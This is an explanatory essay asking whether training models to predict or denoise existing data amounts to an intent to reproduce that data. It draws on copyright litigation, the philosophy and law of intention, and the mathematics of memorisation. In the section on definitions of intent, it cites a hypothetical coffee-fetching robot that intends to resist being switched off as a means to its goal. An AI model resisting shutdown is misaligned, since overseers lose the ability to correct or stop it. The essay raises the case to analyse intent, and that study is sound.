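# Does training a model to imitate data amount to an intent to reproduce that data?

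## Imitation training and the claim under test

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of existing writing. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion first learn to remove noise from existing pictures. Both tasks are imitation objectives, meaning that the model is scored by how well it predicts or restores examples from existing data.

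Some people infer from this that if training consists of getting closer and closer to existing works, then the makers, or even the system itself, must want to reproduce those works. Artists have made a version of this inference in a prominent copyright lawsuit. It conflates several separate claims and relies on facts about training that are easy to get wrong, so an explanation of how training works comes first.

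### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or whitespace. At every position in the text, the model produces a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The right answer for each prediction is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka illustrates this with a chunk of five tokens, which yields four predictions: the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. A mask inside the model stops each prediction from using the token being predicted or any later one.

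Training lowers the loss, a number computed by comparing the model's predictions with the actual text. For language models, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove", and the model has to predict the last word, which we can treat as one token. If the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If it gives "stove" a probability of only 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, which is about 22 times as much. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.605. The loss is zero only when the model puts all of its probability on "stove". Putting probability on "hob" does not reduce the loss on this example, even though "hob" would also be good English.

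Training averages this quantity over many positions. With N tokens to predict, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the actual token at position i and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. If you add up the losses instead of averaging them, you get minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the whole passage. Two tokens in a row with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.09, and their losses add up to 2.408, which is −ln 0.09. So lowering the loss on a passage and raising the probability of that exact passage are the same thing.

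Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss. The training program then changes all the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next batch of text.

Suppose a model chooses among only three tokens and gives "table" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3, and the correct token, "stove", 0.1. With cross-entropy, the push on each token's score equals the target probability, which is 1 for "stove" and 0 for the others, minus the predicted one. The score for "stove" is therefore pushed up by 0.9, while "table" is pushed down by 0.6 and "floor" by 0.3. Applying those pushes directly to the scores would raise the probability of "stove" from 0.1 to about 0.31 and lower the loss from 2.30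 to about 1.18. Real training changes the weights instead of the scores, and in much smaller steps, because the same weights are used to predict every other text.

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a tiny language model in 200 lines of Python. The model learns from a list of names, one character at a time, with 27 possible tokens. Random guessing gives a loss of about 3.3, and Karpathy reduced this to about 2.37 over 1,000 training steps. The typical probability assigned to the correct character therefore rose from just under 4% to 9%.

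### Removing noise

Most well-known image generators are diffusion models, which are trained by denoising. The training program adds random noise to a picture from the dataset, anywhere from a faint grain to total static. The model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and usually a caption, and has to estimate the noise. Subtracting that estimate gives an estimate of the clean picture, so you can describe the task as estimating either the noise or the clean picture.

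The loss here is the squared error. Take a single pixel with a brightness of 0.80, and add noise of +0.30 to get 1.10. If the model estimates the noise at +0.25, the restored pixel comes out at 0.85, which is off by 0.05, and the squared error is 0.0025. The program averages this over the picture and nudges the weights to make it smaller. Then it draws another picture and fresh noise. (Real systems also rescale the picture as they add noise, and many work on a compressed version of it instead of on pixels, but the exercise is the same.)

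The model has little to fill in when the noise is faint, because most of the original is still visible. Heavy noise leaves almost nothing of the original, so the model has to base its estimate on the caption and whatever its weights encode from training. In both cases, training compares the estimate with a specific original.

### Generation is a different process

When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed, no program computes a loss, and there is no source text to match. Karpathy's script makes the split between training and use easy to see, because it has one loop for training and a separate one for generation.

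During generation, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends it to the text and repeats. The model therefore continues from its own earlier output, which it never does during training. If it gives "table" a much higher probability than "stove" where the training text has "stove", the loss is high, but its next prediction still continues from "stove". If the selection rule picks "table" during generation, the model continues from "table".

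The rule for selecting tokens can determine whether a model reproduces a passage from its training data. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each successive token of a 50-token passage from that data. Given the opening words, a rule that always takes the most probable token will reproduce the passage perfectly. A rule that draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, will reproduce all 50 only about one time in 200 (0.9 to the 50th power is 0.005), even though the model's weights are the same. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats as basic the distinction between the distribution over continuations that a model has learned and any particular output, which is a sample from that distribution under some chosen settings.

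Image generation has the same feature. The model starts with random noise and removes it a little at a time, usually guided by the user's prompt. The noise contains no hidden picture for the model to uncover.

After the imitation stage, most commercial language models go through further training on example instructions and responses and on human ratings of their answers. Lin stresses that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter. The claim under test concerns the imitation stage, so anyone applying it to a finished chatbot also has to account for the later stages.

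### The claim as an argument

In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued three companies over image generators: Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. Their complaint, which is also an exhibit in *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023), says that the "primary goal" of a diffusion model is to reconstruct copies of its training data as accurately as possible, and adds, "It is meant to be a duplicate." The passage attributes the goal to the model, but "meant" must refer to someone else's intention, presumably that of the engineers. The artists don't distinguish between the two.

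According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v Stability AI*, Judge William Orrick largely granted Stability AI's motion to dismiss in October 2023 but let the artists amend their case. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed that November, omits the line about a duplicate from the corresponding passage but keeps the main claim. The artists now wrote that a diffusion model's primary objective is to "reconstruct copies of its training images with maximum accuracy and fidelity", and that this ability is not an "incidental side effect".

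The artists had some support from the technical literature. They quoted the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues, who had written that diffusion models "are explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". That is a fair description of the denoising exercise, but it may not describe anyone's aim.

The artists' account of the exercise is less reliable. They wrote in the first complaint that the model finds and stores a sequence of denoising steps for each training image. Standard diffusion training doesn't store any such sequence. It discards the noise after each exercise and adjusts one set of weights that all the images share. Those weights may still end up holding particular images, but it takes experiments to find out.

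The artists made a claim about what the training is for, and they meant it to hold even though most outputs are not copies. They conceded in the same document that an output is generally unlikely to be a close match for any specific training image. Models do sometimes emit training data, which is how Carlini sums up his own findings in *privacy copyright and generative models*.

Charlesworth (2025), a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, makes a related claim in more scholarly form. *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* describes image generators as learning to "rebuild the original" from noise, and argues that AI systems exist to capture and exploit the expressive content of the works that go into them. A company could exploit a novel's style without wanting a copy of the novel, so this falls short of an intent to reproduce. Charlesworth also reports the opposing view,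 that developers don't design models to replicate training data and that models rarely do so, though she calls the claim of rarity dubious. She flatly denies that these systems think or know anything, so on her account any intent would have to belong to the companies.

Spelled out, the inference needs three premises:

1. The training loss is lowest when the model reproduces its training data.
2. Whoever sets a loss intends what would minimise it.
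3. A system trained on a loss acquires the aim of minimising it.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the designers intend to reproduce the data, and premises 1 and 3 imply that the model does. You can accept either conclusion without the other, because a company might want copies from a system that has no aims, and a system might pick up an aim that its makers never intended.

Both routes depend on premise 1, a mathematical claim that can be checked by working out the lowest-loss solution. It is appealing because, in the arithmetic above, the loss on "stove" reaches zero only when the model is certain of "stove". Premise 2 is about people. Developers choose the loss deliberately, and choosing a measure of success looks a lot like choosing a goal, though much depends on what counts as intending something. Premise 3 is about what training leaves behind in the weights. It is appealing because training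 keeps whatever changes lower the loss, which can suggest that the resulting system must aim to lower it. None of the three premises follows from the others, and evidence for one may not support the rest.

The answer matters for predicting behaviour, because a model that aims to reproduce its training data should try to do so in many situations, while a model that merely stores some passages should recite them only under particular prompts and settings. It also matters for responsibility. At a later stage of the artists' case, the court held that they had plausibly alleged that the model was designed to "promote infringement", according to the digital-rights group EFF, which reports the ruling with some alarm. That allegation concerns the model's purpose as well as its output.

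## What it takes to intend an outcome

Premises 2 and 3 depend on what it means to intend or aim at something. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about this, mostly with people in mind, but their distinctions apply to machines better than you might expect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: an intention for the future (she intends to write a review next week), the intention with which someone acts (she is reading the book in order to review it), and doing something intentionally. The claim about imitation training mostly concerns the second, because anyone who says that a company or a model aims to reproduce its training data is saying what the activity is for.

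### Reasons and plans

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense of a request for the person's reason for acting. "No particular reason" is an acceptable answer. The question doesn't apply if the person says "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the twitch people sometimes give as they fall asleep. One action can have many descriptions, and a person may know what she is doing under some of them and not others. For example, a novelist may write down someone else's sentence that she read ten years ago and has forgotten reading. She writes the sentence intentionally, but she doesn't intentionally reproduce it, because she doesn't know that she is reproducing anything.

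Philosophers disagree about whether someone who foresees a result of his action brings it about intentionally. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it will poison the people inside, and says he doesn't care about that because he is only doing his job. She did not count this answer as one that marks an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry disagrees and says that he poisons them intentionally, although he doesn't intend to. *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet 2023) reports that ordinary people make the same distinction. In studies by Joshua Knobe, people who would say that someone brought about a foreseen effect intentionally mostly avoided saying that he intended it. "Intentionally" therefore covers more than "intend", and an argument can switch from one to the other without anyone noticing.

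Anscombe also compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. *Intention* (Thompson 1998), an encyclopedia entry on her book, explains that if the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. An intention works like the shopper's list, and a prediction works like the detective's. Imitation training is like the detective's case, since the program corrects a bad prediction by changing the model's weights and never by changing the text. That alone doesn't settle what the finished model does, because during generation it has no target text to check its output against.

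Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) describes humans as "planning creatures" whose intentions are usually parts of the plans that coordinate what they do over time. This makes intentions more demanding than desires. You can want to play basketball today and finish a paper today, while knowing that you can't do both. Intending both would be irrational, because an intention is a commitment that has to fit with your other commitments and your beliefs.

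People who intend a result also look for means to it. Bratman's example is a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. If he intends to be at the track by 9 a.m., he will work out how to get there. He expects the wear but doesn't intend it, so he won't work out how to cause it, and presumably he wouldn't look for rougher ground if the course turned out to be soft. Looking for means can therefore be a sign that someone intends a result, and so can stopping once they have it. In another of Bratman's examples, a player trying to hit a target in a video game stops when he sees that he has hit it.

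### Direct and oblique intent

A runner may expect to wear down his sneakers without aiming to. Lawyers have to decide how to treat such side effects when the expected result is a death. They call it direct intent when someone brings about a result because he wants it, as an end or as a means, and oblique intent when he doesn't want the result but foresees it as nearly certain.

The distinction between intending a result and foreseeing it goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, applies it by asking whether the action would have failed if the result had not occurred. For example, a man named Barrett exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends, and the explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby. A court convicted him of murder. But his plan would have gone just as well if nobody had died, so on Duff's account he did not intend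 to kill anyone. Duff would still hold him fully responsible if he was certain that the bomb would kill.

A person directly intends the means they use to reach a goal, even if they dislike those means. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a pair of cases from Bratman's later work, in which one bomber kills schoolchildren to terrorise the enemy and another bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Only the first bomber needs the deaths for his plan to work. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his motive.

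Oblique intent, where a defendant foresees a result without aiming at it, can be enough for murder in England and Wales. Under the direction from the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may infer intent only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this. The American Model Penal Code treats acting "knowingly" as separate from acting "purposely" and ranks it just below. A company that doesn't want copies might therefore still be held responsible for copies it knows will be made, but this is a different accusation from saying that it aims to copy.

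### Definitions that could apply to software

Ashton, a computer scientist, drew on this case law to write definitions that a court could apply to an algorithm. He assumes that intent doesn't require a human brain, but it does require an agent that can choose among actions, predict their results with some model of the world, and prefer some states of the world to others.

He then lists twelve requirements for a good definition. The agent's action must cause the result, or the agent must at least expect it to, so a football spectator can't intend a win that he has no way to influence. The agent must foresee the result according to its own beliefs, but the result need not be likely. An assassin who hits a target with a very long shot still killed intentionally. Intent also must not depend on success, so a student who garbles the poem still meant to recite it. A photocopier can produce a perfect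 page without intending anything. The closeness of a copy is therefore weak evidence for or against intent.

The last condition in Ashton's own definition of direct intent is too broad to separate copying that someone aims at from copying that someone puts up with. The agent must have had a choice, must be able to observe or infer the result, must foresee that the action can cause it, and must aim at it. But Ashton also accepts an "implicit aim", which exists whenever the agent had another available action that was less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this gives Mr Barrett direct intent, because he could have stayed at home. Ashton considers whether the clause is too strong and defends it as a reflection of what courts do when they can't know what someone was thinking. It may be a sensible rule for courts, but it counts nearly every foreseen and avoidable side effect as directly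 intended.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that excludes side effects. Roughly, you intend an outcome if you would not have needed to act as you did had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. More precisely, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become at least as good for the agent as the one it took, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

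In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 30, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gets him 70, and leaving it alone gets him 0. If he were guaranteed the payout whether or not he started the fire, leaving the garage alone would get him 100, so he wouldn't burn it. This shows that he intended the payout. If the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed instead, leaving the garage alone would still get him 0 and he would still burn it, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

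This simple version fails when someone has several reasons and no single one is enough. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, donating leaves her 6 ahead. If you guarantee her one of the benefits whether or not she donates, not donating gets her only 4, so she still donates. If you guarantee two, not donating gets her 8, so she stops. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would jointly remove the need to act, and no smaller part of that set would do so. All three benefits qualify. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, does not, because removing it from a set never changes whether she would donate.

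The last refinement deals with luck. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal gets lost and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance, the spy wanted that result but didn't intentionally cause it. The definition therefore attaches intent to an outcome in particular circumstances, and it looks for the smallest set of circumstances as well as the smallest set of outcomes. In symbols, the main condition is

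$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility U from its actual policy π. The right side is its expected utility from some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ when, in the circumstances W, the outcomes Y are fixed at the values they would have had under π.

The means to an intended outcome also count as intended, as they do in law. If a robot can fetch coffee only by acquiring beans, working the espresso machine and resisting being switched off, it intends each of those steps, because it would skip any step that someone else had already taken care of.

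Nobody can read a utility function off a language model, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version of the definition, in which you fix the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. They proved that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best available choice whatever you fix and switches only when another choice is strictly better. Real systems meet that description only roughly.

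They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A follow-up study, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reuses one of the cases. A user says he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help. When he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 tells him to take the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 intended to get him to call an ambulance, because its answer changed once the ambulance was certain.

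This example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence. The extra sentence changes which advice is sensible, and a program with two stored answers, one for messages that mention an ambulance, would behave the same way. In the follow-up study, researchers also noted that a model that answers at random will often change its answer for no reason, so they scored models on many multiple-choice questions. They counted a case only if the model chose a helpful option and then, with that outcome guaranteed, switched to a different helpful one. Within each model family, the smallest models scored lowest, and the best models of the time had nearly perfect scores.

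A game in the first study is more persuasive because it includes a control. The researchers told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. In the control, the user mentioned an apple instead, and GPT-4 kept hinting. Its behaviour changed in response to the outcome it had been told to bring about, not just to the mention of any fruit.

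### What intention is easily mistaken for

A thing can have a causal tendency, a disposition or a function without having an aim of its own. A causal tendency means only that one thing regularly leads to another, as running wears down shoes. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave a certain way in certain conditions, as glass tends to break when something hits it. The follow-up study describes the "character traits" of language models as behavioural tendencies of this kind, without any claim about inner states. A thing's function is what someone built it to do, or what a selection process kept it for doing.

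Of these, function is the most likely to cause confusion in an argument about training, because a program's function can differ from its aim. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to play a video game called CoinRun, collecting a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right as before. Ward and colleagues apply their test for intent to the case where the coin was directly in front of the program. The program still went on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin, at least not as a sufficient reason by itself, even though the researchers had trained it to collect coins. Programs trained with coins in many different places did go after the coin.

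Goal-directed activity falls between a disposition and a full human intention. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such activity, like a spider's, from both involuntary behaviour and intentional action. For followers of Anscombe, acting for a reason includes knowing what you are doing and why, and a spider crossing a floor presumably has no such knowledge. Premise 3 requires only the spider's kind of aim, so it could be true of a system that has no idea what it is doing.

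Everyday cases of reproduction fall at different points along this range. A tape recorder's function is to copy, and it does so almost perfectly. But it will play a song to the end even if the same song is already playing in the room, and it won't look for another copy if the tape jams, so any intent belongs to the person who pressed the button.

A parrot is harder to classify. Suppose it squawks "good morning" whenever its owner comes downstairs. It might do this purely out of habit, or to get a nut. To find out, the owner could give it the nut first and see whether it goes quiet. He could also start rewarding a whistle equally well. If the parrot readily switches to whistling, it was using the phrase to get nuts, not to match anyone's words.

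A person can hear an advertising jingle so often that she can't help knowing it by heart. If someone sings the first half, she will finish it, perhaps without noticing. She has memorised the jingle and is disposed to recite it, but she never set out to learn it and may wish she could forget it. If she later sings it to annoy her brother, she does intend to reproduce it, but she uses the same memory, so we can't infer the intent from what is stored.

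A student who recites a poem to pass an exam may not love the poem, but she directly intends to recite it correctly, because that is her means of passing. If she forgets a line, she will try to recover it from the rhyme, and she won't swap in a synonym that scans just as well, because she would lose marks.

A forger who copies a signature onto a cheque is the clearest case of someone intending to reproduce an original. A forger who paints a new picture and sells it as a lost Vermeer has studied real Vermeers as closely as he can, but he wants only their style, since an exact copy of a known painting would ruin the scheme. Close study of existing works is therefore consistent with either aim.

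### Three tests for an intent to reproduce

If a person or a system has a direct intent to reproduce a source, you should be able to find three things:

1. Its behaviour changes when the reproduction is already secured.
2. If you block one route to the reproduction, it finds another.
3. It prefers the source's wording to new wording that fits equally well.

Under the first test, the Ward definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed. Bratman's video-game player is an everyday example. The test works only if the guaranteed outcome is the one the agent wants. A woman who wants to sing a song herself won't stop because it comes on the radio, and a printer who wants a thousand copies won't stop at one. Under the second test, an agent that intends an outcome looks for ways to bring it about. Bratman's runner doesn't intend to wear out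 his sneakers, because he never looks for ways to do it.

The third test needs a fair comparison, as Peet's main example shows. A man called Ben pumps poisonous gas into a house for money and then discovers a family inside. Peet argues that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. Choosing something over a bad alternative is weak evidence of aiming at it. A system that picks a famous sentence over a clumsy paraphrase may only prefer good sentences, so the paraphrase has to be just as good as the original.

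Each test is easy to pass by accident. A thermostat passes something like the first, since it stops heating once the room is warm, and water flowing around a stone passes something like the second. The woman with the jingle passes the third without trying, because the original words are the only ones that come to her. It is much harder to pass all three for the same source, as the student and the cheque forger do. The tests also cover only direct intent. Someone who doesn't want copies but knows that they are virtually certain could fail all three, so the companies' foresight needs separate treatment.

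A serious objection to using these tests on software is that a program's output depends on its input, and every test changes the input, so we should expect the output to change. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and they describe a case where it seems to misfire. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that gave instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named them, or the new sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which.

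One reply is that we judge people in the same way. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told a jury that you can't take the top of a man's head off and look at his intent, so you have to go by what he did and said and by the circumstances. The objection shows only that a single changed answer proves very little. The translation test went wrong because the added sentence both secured the outcome and named the explosive. Naming C-4 in both versions would have separated the two effects, much as the apple did in the banana game. With repeated trials and controls like these, we can distinguish behaviour that tracks an outcome from behaviour that merely reacts to new words.

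These tests can't show that a system has reasons in Anscombe's sense. A system that passed all of them might still lack such reasons, as a very capable spider would. But that limit matters less for a system that fails. If a model behaves the same when the copy already exists, doesn't look for another way to produce it when the first is blocked, and shows no preference for the copy over fresh wording, then saying that it aims to reproduce its training data doesn't help predict what it will do.

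## What the training loss rewards

According to premise 1, the training loss is lowest when the model reproduces its training data. This is true of only one of the two quantities that people call "loss".

### Training loss and expected loss

The training loss is an average over the texts in the training set. Developers usually regard those texts as a sample from a much wider range of writing, called the source distribution, which includes plenty of text that nobody has collected. The expected loss is the average that the model would get over that whole range. If c is a context (the text so far), x is the token that follows it, and q(x | c) is the probability that the model gives to that token, the expected loss is

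$$L_{\text{source}} = \mathbb{E}_{(c,x)\sim P}\left[-\ln q(x \mid c)\right]$$

where P is the source distribution. Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly, so researchers estimate it on held-out data, meaning texts that the model never trained on. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) calls it the population loss or test loss, and calls the difference between the two losses the generalization gap.

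We can work out which predictions make the training loss as low as possible. Suppose that a context occurs n times in the training set, and that token v comes next in $c_v$ of those cases. Together, these n predictions add the following amount to the total loss:

$$-\sum_v c_v \ln q_v = n\left[H(\hat p) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q)\right], \qquad \hat p_v = \frac{c_v}{n}$$

The first term, the entropy H, depends on how varied the continuations are, and the model can't change it. The second term, the KL divergence, measures the mismatch between the observed frequencies and the model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The training loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the observed frequencies after every context. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) describes this solution,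 the empirical optimum, as a fully "memorized" model of the data.

If "the cat" occurs twice in the training set, followed once by "sat" and once by "ran", the best prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693. A model that gives "sat" a probability of 0.9 and "ran" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.204. If a context occurs only once, the best prediction gives its one continuation a probability of 1.

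The same algebra works for the expected loss, with true probabilities in place of observed frequencies. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states that the expected loss is lowest when the model gives each word the probability it has in the source distribution, given the preceding context. Such a model will recite a text only to the extent that the source makes the text predictable.

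### A corpus of three sentences

Suppose the whole training set is "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog slept". The empirical optimum starts every sentence with "the", continues with "cat" two times in three and "dog" one time in three, and then uses only verbs that follow that animal in the training set. It generates each of the three training sentences a third of the time, and no others. Its loss isn't zero, because "the cat" can be followed by either "sat" or "ran". Each sentence has probability 1/3, so the loss is ln 3 per sentence, or about 0.366 per word.

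The training set never has "ran" after "the dog", so a model that fully minimizes the training loss gives the sentence "the dog ran" a probability of zero, and its loss on that sentence is infinite.

Two other models fit the training set less closely. A smoothed model takes 90% of each prediction from the observed frequencies and spreads the other 10% evenly over all six words in the vocabulary. A pattern model ignores which animal came before the verb and gives "sat", "ran" and "slept" a probability of 1/3 each. To calculate expected losses, we also need a source distribution, so we assume the pattern model exactly matches the language these sentences came from.

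| Model | Training loss per word | Loss per word on "the dog ran" | Expected loss per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical optimum | 0.366 | infinite | infinite |
| Smoothed model | 0.443 | 1.777 | 0.987 |
| Pattern model | 0.578 | 0.732 | 0.578 |

The model with the lowest training loss does worst on the new sentence, and the one with the highest does best. The pattern model also produces a sentence outside the training set four times out of nine.

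As early as 1994, *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* warned that overtraining can produce a model that essentially memorizes its training data, with an entropy close to zero on that data and a high entropy on a test corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that only regurgitates a random training text. If the training texts contain no errors, this model makes none either, but the paper counts it as a failure at density estimation (matching the distribution the texts came from), which it calls the basic goal of statistical language modeling. The paper also shows that models which do fit that distribution should be expected to make mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one fresh from the imitation stage) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, whereas a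 perfect copier wouldn't make up any.

A real language model can't reach an infinite loss, because softmax gives every token at least a tiny probability. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that a simplified softmax model can approach the lowest possible training loss only as its weights grow without limit. In the three-sentence corpus, if the model's score for "slept" after "the dog" is 10 higher than its score for every other word, the loss on "slept" is about 0.0002 and the loss on "ran" is about 10. Widening the lead to 20 lowers the loss on the training sentence by at most 0.0002 but raises the loss on "the dog ran" by 10.

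### Almost every long context is unique

In one sense, the difference between the two losses vanishes with enough data. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the standard theorem that maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, is consistent. This means that if some setting of the model can match the source distribution, the training optimum approaches that distribution as the data grows without limit. For example, a trillion-word corpus contains "the cat" so often that the observed frequencies of the words that follow it are close to the true ones.

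Long contexts, by contrast, rarely repeat. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are around 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, and no corpus will ever contain more than a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. Izzo studied Pythia, a family of openly released research models that process text in stretches of 2,048 tokens. He estimated that a random context from the training data has at most about a 1% chance of occurring there more than once, word for word. When a long string does recur, it is usually part of a longer duplicate. Given the first 20 or so tokens of a training text, the empirical optimum would therefore nearly always reproduce the rest word for word.

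The empirical optimum is also undefined for any context that isn't in the training data. Our three-sentence corpus has no frequencies to copy after "the bird", so every prediction there gives the same training loss. Such contexts never come up when a model at the empirical optimum generates from scratch, but they matter a lot when someone types a prompt, because most prompts are new. The model's response then depends on how its weights generalize from other texts, which the training loss alone doesn't determine.

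### The best possible denoiser

For image generators, the case for premise 1 is stronger. The exercise is to recover a clean picture from a noisy one with the smallest possible squared error. Usually more than one picture in the training set could have produced the noisy version. If training picture $x_i$ is the right answer with probability $w_i$, the guess m that minimises the expected squared error $\sum_i w_i \lVert m - x_i\rVert^2$ is the weighted average of the candidates. The noise follows a bell curve whose width is the noise level s, so the weights depend on how far each training picture is from the noisy picture x:

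$$D(x) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2s^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2s^2\right)}$$

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the empirical optimal denoiser. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) describes it as a guessing game about which training picture had noise added to it. If the training set consists of a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, the denoiser calculates how likely each is to be the original and returns an average of the two, weighted by those probabilities.

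The smallest interesting case has two "pictures" of one pixel each, with values −1 and +1. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses it as an example. The squared distances from x to the two points differ by 4x, so the weight on +1 is $e^{2x/s^2}$ times the weight on −1, and the weighted average simplifies to

$$D(x) = \tanh\left(\frac{x}{s^2}\right)$$

Suppose the noisy pixel is at 0.5. The last column of this table assumes that −1 and +1 are just two draws from a bell curve with the same mean (0) and variance (1), in which case the guess with the lowest expected loss is $x/(1+s^2)$.

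| Noise level s | Weight on +1 | Best guess for the training set | Best guess for the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.495 |

With heavy noise, the two guesses are similar and neither looks like a training picture. The training loss rewards a blur because the noisy input could have come from many different points. With light noise, the two guesses are very different. The empirical optimum treats 0.5 as a badly corrupted +1, because no other training point could plausibly have produced it. If the source is a bell curve, 0.5 is an ordinary value and should stay almost where it is.

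During generation, the program uses the denoiser repeatedly while it lowers the noise level, moving the sample part of the way to the denoiser's guess each time. The textbook's rule for L equally spaced steps, counting down from $\ell = L$ to 1, is

$$x_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\right)x + \frac{1}{\ell}\,D(x)$$

A sample that starts at x = 0.5 with a noise level of 2 and takes four steps moves to 0.406, 0.330, 0.324, and then 0.861. It doesn't reach +1 because the noise level at the last step, 0.5, is still quite high. With 20 steps, the last noise level is 0.1, and the sample ends at +1 to more than 20 decimal places. The last step discards the current sample and keeps only the denoiser's guess, which at low noise is nearly always a training point.

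The path first drifts towards the middle and then turns outwards. Above a noise level of 1, the denoiser's estimate is always closer to zero than the sample is. Below 1, zero becomes unstable, and a sample slightly to the right of it moves towards +1. A sample at exactly zero stays there, but random noise essentially never lands on it. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) analyses the same two points and compares the split to a physical system that has to settle into one of two equivalent states.

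The result carries over to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and to real pictures. *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (2024) proves that with the exact optimum, samples can end only on training points, apart from a finite number of exceptions. A model can also reproduce training images without matching the optimum at every noise level. In *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024), researchers took the optimal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and badly corrupted its guesses at the intermediate noise levels. They made the corruption fade as the noise went to zero, and the samples still ended on training images.

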